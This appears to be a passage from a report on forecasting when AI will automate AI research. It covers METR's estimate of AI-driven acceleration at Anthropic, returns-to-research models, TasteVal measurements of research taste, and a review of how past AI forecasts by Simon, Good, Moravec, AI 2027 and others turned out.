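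There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose whether a finding depended significantly on redacted information. It had less control over its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast.

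METR still depended on Anthropic for data and access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also warned that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticized redactions.

METR says the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence suggests, or lower if non-AI causes mattered more or the historical pace was unusually slow. More months of data would help with the short baseline, and harder, less clearly defined test tasks would help with saturation. Neither would make the redacted evidence public, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

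## Turning a rate of progress into a date

To turn a rate into a date, a forecaster has to decide how far away the milestone is and whether the rate will change before then. In its update of November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods differ mainly in which trend they extend and in whether they allow for AI speeding up its own development.

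### Straight lines

The simplest projection divides the remaining distance by the current rate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that, in METR's analysis, Anthropic's AECI score has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. At the new rate, a milestone 30 points above today's best model would be about one year away instead of two. But nobody knows what score an AI needs to replace a research team, and an error of ten points in that threshold would move the date by about four months.

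Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes the related criticism that forecasters extend trends in what is easy to measure instead of tracking how close AI is to doing AI research. A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons, for example, has to guess how long a task an AI must handle before it can take over all coding, and whether each doubling will come faster than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that the guess about doublings alone could move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

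The AI Futures Project now also extrapolates AI's research taste, its skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It places AI on a scale of human researchers and extends the recent trend in a straight line until AI matches the best of them. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The date depends heavily on AI's starting point. If AI needs a year to climb from the level of a median researcher to that of the best one, starting a third of that distance below the median would delay its arrival by four months.

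### Extending uplift and automation

Researcher uplift has grown too quickly for a straight line to fit well, so forecasters extend it exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect from an AI that can replace a company's programmers. They subtract one because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help.

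Merged code at Anthropic shows how unstable the doubling time can be. Kwa's simple formula gives uplifts of 1.58, 2.41 and 2.83 for the last quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026, so uplift minus one rose from 0.58 to 1.41 to 1.83. The first increase implies a doubling every 2.3 months, and the second every 8 months. If the milestone needed an uplift of 25, an illustrative figure, it would arrive in February 2027 at the faster rate and in November 2028 at the slower one.

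Extending the share of research that AI has automated raises a different problem, since a share cannot pass 100%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Three curves through those two points give very different dates:

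| Curve | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The share doubles about every month | 100% in October 2026 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | The odds, automated work divided by the rest, grow at a steady percentage rate | 99% in April 2027 |
| Straight line | The share rises by 5 percentage points a month | 100% in November 2027 |

The exponential has already failed, because Anthropic still had human researchers in October, when METR was interviewing them. The data so far are not enough to tell the other two apart. The last few percent of the work may also be the hardest to automate, and by Amdahl's law they would then limit the overall speed. Lifland and colleagues extend Anthropic's chart of automation levels and estimate that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in late 2027.

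### Returns to research

None of these curves includes the effect of better AI on the speed of research. To add it, suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also takes more research than the one before.

Returns to research, r, count the doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research input, so one doubling of efficiency requires that input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The amount of new research per doubling grows by the same factor. Since researchers work through it at twice the speed, each doubling takes

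2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer. The table starts from a first doubling of six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |
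| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20.5 months. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to an unlimited r.

The first doubling could be much shorter than six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Adding that many researchers would shorten every doubling in the table by the same factor, but it would not change whether each doubling is shorter or longer than the last.

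### Estimates of r

Most published estimates of r divide the growth of efficiency in a field by the growth of its research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several and adds a new one, based mainly on the cost of running models. The last column applies the formula to the central estimate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
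|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision, older estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues explain why even that estimate could be wrong. Growing compute may have inflated the measured gains from research, which would make the estimate of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Researchers measured effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, and that count depends on how they defined the field.

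Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use an average r of about 1.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work would normally keep progress from even doubling. If doubling the researchers only doubled progress and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17.

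The formula also sets no minimum on how long one round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this duration the generation time and shows that capabilities can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless it shrinks toward zero. Any minimum length for a training run therefore keeps capability finite at every date, though progress could still be faster than exponential, as in one of Ord's examples, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. A minimum generation time matters little for a milestone a few improvements away, but it rules out the last part of the r = 2 series, where the doublings take days and then hours.

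### From METR's figures to 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) combines these ideas in a large simulation with three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. Each stage speeds up the next, though compute for experiments limits the speedup. In the fastest runs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability take less time than the last, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. Data support only some of the parameters, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

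The November update begins by interpreting METR's assessment of Anthropic as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. METR's benchmark estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, and METR credited AI with about 80% of it. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, or a 1.72-fold acceleration. METR also gave a rounder estimate of a doubling, and taking 80% of that on a log scale gives nearly the same result (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

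The figure is much less certain than this agreement suggests. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole acceleration implies a range of about 1.2 to 2.6 for AI's part. If AI deserves only 44% of the credit, as Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute could imply, then AI's part of a twofold acceleration is a factor of 1.36.

Lifland and colleagues then apply several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
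|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 | The surviving runs describe the real world |
| Straight line in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no real help a year ago, December if staff reports of uplift are right |
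| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | Software progress alone can sustain an acceleration |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The trend continues without speeding up |
| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially |

February 2027 is about three months after the update and mid-2028 is about nineteen months after it, so the longest wait is roughly six times the shortest. The filtered model is faster than the straight line in research taste because it lets AI speed up progress further and usually starts from better AI. In its median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

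The forecast also depends on how quickly AI's contribution has grown. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when they keep only runs in which AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November had grown even more steeply. If the figure rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the extra speed (the amount above 1) doubled every 3.3 months. The estimate based on Anthropic's merged code was about 1.5 for the second quarter. With that starting point, the extra speed would have doubled only about once a year, and the forecast should move later still.

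The filter is the weakest step. Even under the group's most aggressive assumptions, published in August, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. Filtering keeps those runs, which have the most extreme parameters, and discards the rest. This is reasonable if METR's figure is exact, but less so if it could be wrong. Suppose METR would report 1.7 or more in 80% of cases where that was true and in 10% of cases where it was not. Starting from a 4% chance, the report would raise the probability to only 25%. Those error rates are invented, and a forecaster could reasonably answer that the model deserved little trust in the first place, but that would also be a reason to distrust the runs that survive the filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

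The straight line in research taste still gives 2027 and does not depend on the filter in the same way, so it supports the group's forecast better than the February date does. Everyone in the group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

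### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built his model in February 2026 as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C the amount of compute and f the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, and AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay the research. When f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when f is 99%, a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

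The second equation converts capability into automation. C times S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Automating more of the work takes less extra effective compute when v is larger.

Kwa ran the model many times with randomly chosen parameters. The median date for 99% automation was 2032 (he gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. In the middle of his range for v, raising automation from 50% to 73% requires 17 times the effective compute, which takes a little over a year at that rate. If AI had automated 37.5% of research tasks (the middle of his range for f) in January 2026, constant 13-fold growth would bring 99% automation in late 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, so the date depends more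 on the steady trend and the guess for v than on feedback.

Varying v alone across Kwa's range moves the date in this simple calculation from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2034. Kwa also found that v and β had the largest effects in the full model. No one has measured v directly, but Kwa suggests measuring it by repeating uplift studies over time or by giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones.

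The model makes three deliberately cautious assumptions: AI never automates all of the research, extra work on automated tasks cannot replace human work on the others, and capabilities cannot grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. It also treats coding and research taste as a single skill. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

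METR's later findings fit Kwa's parameters poorly. He gives labor only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labor and compute, so automation speeds up research only modestly. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by helping researchers, and algorithms supply two thirds of progress, then algorithmic progress had to be about twice as fast. For that to happen, AI must have automated about 87% of research tasks if labor's weight is at the top of Kwa's range, and about 97% if it is in the middle. Anthropic's figure in August was 26%, though it counts only work that AI did with little supervision. Either labor matters more than Kwa assumed, or METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration.

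### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that even fully automated research would cause a runaway acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and companies may need better AI simply to avoid slowing down. He says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

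Naam published his case in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and argued in part that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's evidence weakens that argument but does not refute his main claim. AI could double the pace of research even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep going without more people and chips. His claim also doesn't rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since the straight-line trend in research taste reaches that level without any further feedback. His claim is more relevant to what happens afterwards.

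How strong the feedback loop must be is also uncertain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a calculation by METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues of how much each additional ECI point must increase research effort for progress to sustain itself. They put the threshold at 0.154, or about 15% more effort per point, and use reported uplift to estimate the actual increase at about 0.09. On those numbers, the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong, far less than Naam's 5 to 10 times. Their estimate leaves out improvements in research taste.

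Tadepalli's paper divides the loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a chip can do on those tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of task, people become the bottleneck. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AI researchers stops growing. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1, and the lower return determines the long-run pace.

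For efficiency, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research labor growth of 0.86, both on a log scale, which gives the 1.07 in the earlier table. For capability, he combines the growth of time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which leads to returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

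Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against interpreting this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations sample only from ranges that cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

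That rate depends heavily on what researchers measure. Growth of 0.92 on a log scale means the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found for training, returns would be 2.1 instead of 1.07, and each doubling would take about 70% as long as the last instead of 96%. Tadepalli has good reason to focus on the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But his main source infers those costs from the prices of a small set of open models.

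The capability estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but a ten-minute decision about which project to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of debugging. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a compute shortage would stop the acceleration.

### Measuring research judgment

Research taste has a large effect in the AI Futures Model, but forecasters have had to guess how quickly it improves. TasteVal is an attempt to measure part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight machine-learning research tasks that separate choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test decides what to try and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs each experiment. Every attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions,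 at least two per task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards.

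By contrast, the models' final scores, measured against the expert's score, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both results can be right because scores often improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better score can be equivalent to many more hours of chip time. If doubling the chip time raises a score by only 10%, a model that scores 10% higher gets a multiplier of 2. The multiplier is more useful for forecasting how far compute for experiments will stretch, and the scores are more useful for judging how much better the resulting methods are.

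Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model with the August parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, but replaced his rate of taste improvement with the faster trend from TasteVal. In his parameters, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, compared with every 4.6 points in the TasteVal data since December 2025. The change raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

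The change assumes that all of research taste improves as fast as the part TasteVal measures. Every TasteVal task has a clear score and fast feedback, and none requires choosing which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. The drops were proportionally similar, so hiding the scoring method might lower the multipliers without slowing their growth.

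None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented component, and none of the human submissions did either. The models improved mainly by tuning and combining known methods. If the next stage of progress needs new ideas, the three-month doubling time may not last, and the 2028 date would lose most of its support.

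## How past forecasts of rapid progress turned out

Most current projections point to 2027 or later, so nobody can check them yet. Among older forecasts, some extended trends in computing power, while others extended test scores or relied on the judgment of people in the field. Some of these forecasts overestimated the pace of progress and others underestimated it.

### How to score a forecast

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely to judge. The choice of definition alone can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

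Quotations also need checking. A 1970 article in *Life*, which misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald", quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it.

Forecasts of inputs, such as computing speed, should be scored separately from forecasts of capabilities. Someone who predicts that computers will match the brain's speed by 2010, and that human-level AI will follow, could be right about the speed but wrong about human-level AI.

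Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the boldest ones. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, found less dramatic expectations. About 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. Larger collections of forecasts have biases too. Of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that drawing on groups selected for optimism makes the median predicted date around two decades earlier.

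A list of failed forecasts is also biased toward making the field look too optimistic. Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. Nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2060 was too late.

One way to keep failed predictions in the record is to publish every forecast and grade them all. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event looked beforehand, since a forecaster can raise the rate by predicting only events that already seem likely.

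### Simon and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the full passage is less sweeping than this quotation, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. People did still hold those jobs in 1980, but the technical claim failed because machines could not do every kind of work. Simon made no accompanying hardware forecast that could be scored separately.

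Muehlhauser traces how the forecasts of I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at all intellectual work, within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

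In 1962, Good estimated a cost of roughly $500 million, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, but he argued mostly by analogy. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that one with a human baby's would then be far more expensive but not much harder to design. All his dates passed without such a machine. His claim that it would set off an explosion of further progress depends on building one, so it remains untested.

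### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued explicitly from hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls estimating in the 1970s that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers managed about 10⁶. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that rate, closing the millionfold gap would take thirty years, but Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could close it sooner by connecting a million cheap chips. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that ten years might be enough, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

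In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2010, although the hardware for it did. The supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, ten times the 10¹⁴ that Grace (2015) quotes from Moravec's later work on the brain.

Moravec moved his predicted date thirty years later, much more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would explain. If hardware gets a hundred times cheaper every decade, raising that estimate a hundredfold delays the date by only ten years.

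Access to hardware may explain more. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines, and he expected brain-equivalent hardware to be cheap in the 2020s. A graphics card sold to gamers in 2022 could perform close to 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly his estimate for the brain, so that forecast held on his figures. AI has also improved greatly since researchers got cheap chips. If his argument is right, his 1988 forecast was wrong because it counted from the first machine that was fast enough, which most researchers could not use.

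Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same kind of extrapolation around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. Their forecast cannot be judged yet. Whether the hardware part was right depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and published estimates differ so much that a hardware forecast can hardly be proved wrong. Moravec's first figure was 10¹², while Yudkowsky used 10¹⁷ in 1996. If hardware improves a hundredfold per decade, that difference amounts to 25 years.

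*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this method with "a surprisingly good track record", especially compared with what most people at the time would have said. The comparison is fair, but the praise depends on AGI arriving roughly on schedule and gives little weight to the fact that one of the three pioneers first predicted 2010. In 1996, Yudkowsky calculated that computing speed would become unlimited in about 2025, which was wrong.

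In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a brain-like system, whereas earlier forecasters had asked when computers would match the brain's speed. She allowed for algorithms improving over time, and her median date was 2050.

It is too early to call that date wrong, but compute and algorithms have improved faster than forecasters of this school expected in 2020. Tom Davidson's later model used the same estimate of training needs, added the effect of AI on research, and first gave 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that both inputs then grew faster than he assumed, and that correcting for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra has since written that she underestimated AI capabilities. Moravec had made a different error, expecting capability to follow hardware too quickly.

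### The 2012 study of AI predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Predictions of human-level AI made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. More than a third put it between 16 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

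Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data contained no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or another argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

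Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but AGI researchers' predictions look more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers.

The clustering remains after the correction, which suggests that many forecasters were not responding much to new evidence, because their predicted dates moved later as time passed. The study's other comparison is weaker. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in the same way as the rest, and concluded that newer predictions might share their errors. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so these 15 are mostly old forecasts and provide little evidence about the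 methods people used later.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight, which is useful for judging a forecast based on engineering speed. People can predict grind, meaning steady work that mainly takes effort and money, fairly well. They are much worse at predicting insight, meaning when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala therefore ask anyone who forecasts from a steady trend to show that AI needs only grind. They also found reasons to expect poor judgment from experts who get no feedback, and in 2012 almost no one forecasting human-level AI got any. Forecasters can now get feedback within months by predicting benchmark scores or research speed.

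### Code written by AI and Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code between June and September of that year, and that it might write essentially all code by about March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt concluded in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. In August 2026 Anthropic still described Claude's share of its merged production code as a "large majority". That could be above or below 90%, and it covers only one company, which uses AI unusually heavily.

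Even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write would have described the engineering process rather than AI capability. In an earlier Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's staff reported speedups of only 20% to 40%, although AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

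In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. A fuller description by its CEO, Dario Amodei, also included millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Greenblatt made Anthropic's forecast testable. He argued that the AI it described should be able to carry on AI research with virtually no human help, so the forecast is false if AI clearly cannot do that by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had not given a probability, and its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%.

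Greenblatt did not want to wait until 2027, so he also worked backward to find what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. He took the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of AI automating its own development, and shortened its remaining timeline to 60% of its length. The last column below compares his checkpoints with evidence from Anthropic. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt meant the speed of research engineers, while Kwa's formula estimates the uplift of researchers.

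| Date | What Greenblatt's reconstruction required | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast | Uplift of 2.4 in the first quarter, by Kwa's simple formula |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast | Uplift of 2.8 in the second quarter, by the same formula |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast | Informal staff reports of about 12 times |
| December 2026 | Research engineering virtually fully automated | In August, AI did 26% of research and development with only high-level supervision |

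Progress in the first half of 2026 was close to a path that Greenblatt had considered very unlikely. The December checkpoint is much more demanding, and the 26% figure is far short of it. Anthropic's forecast could still come true, but that would require automating the remaining work very quickly.

Greenblatt underestimated progress in his expectations for early 2027. He expected engineering at the leading companies to be about twice as fast by then. He also cited METR's trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and with a doubling time of four months, the trend would have passed 16 hours around the end of March. That measurement is very uncertain, so the exact month is unreliable, but progress was probably well ahead of the trend he used.

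### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. This was faster than the team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that others expected it even later. It suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later complained of substantial errors in news reports about the group's changing dates.

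The scenario made many claims that could be checked. These come from the group's own grading in February and August 2026:

| Claim in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
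| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Leading US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months behind on ECI |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group preferred this figure, which gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Those figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which had mostly grown on schedule, while software benchmarks and AI's contribution to research lagged.

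A mistake in the original graph also changed one of the grades. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect path the group had displayed.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in AI 2027. AI's effect on software research still lagged far behind the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of that effect at the scenario's starting point. Three months later, they inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment and judged that this put the measure five months ahead of AI 2027.

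The grade changed so much because it depends on an estimate of a speedup that nobody can observe directly. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 implies that algorithmic progress was about twice as fast in November, slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule. If the overall speedup was 1.2, the low end of AI's contribution implied by METR's range, algorithmic progress was only 1.3 times as fast and the scenario would still be too optimistic.

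The group's forecasting model missed in the other direction. Even its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Well-calibrated forecasters should see a 4% event about once in 25 attempts, so one surprise does not prove that the model was bad. But if METR's figure is right, every member's version predicted progress that was too slow.

Their dates moved just as sharply. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median for fully automated coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027. By November 2026, the whole group thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland had once set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, although his model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he was glad he had done so, because 2030 then looked more accurate. The November forecast suggests that December 2028 may have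 been the better estimate.

### What panels got right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly junior, and many had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to predict scores on three of the same benchmarks for January 2026. Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches human experts.

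| Benchmark | Panel's median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
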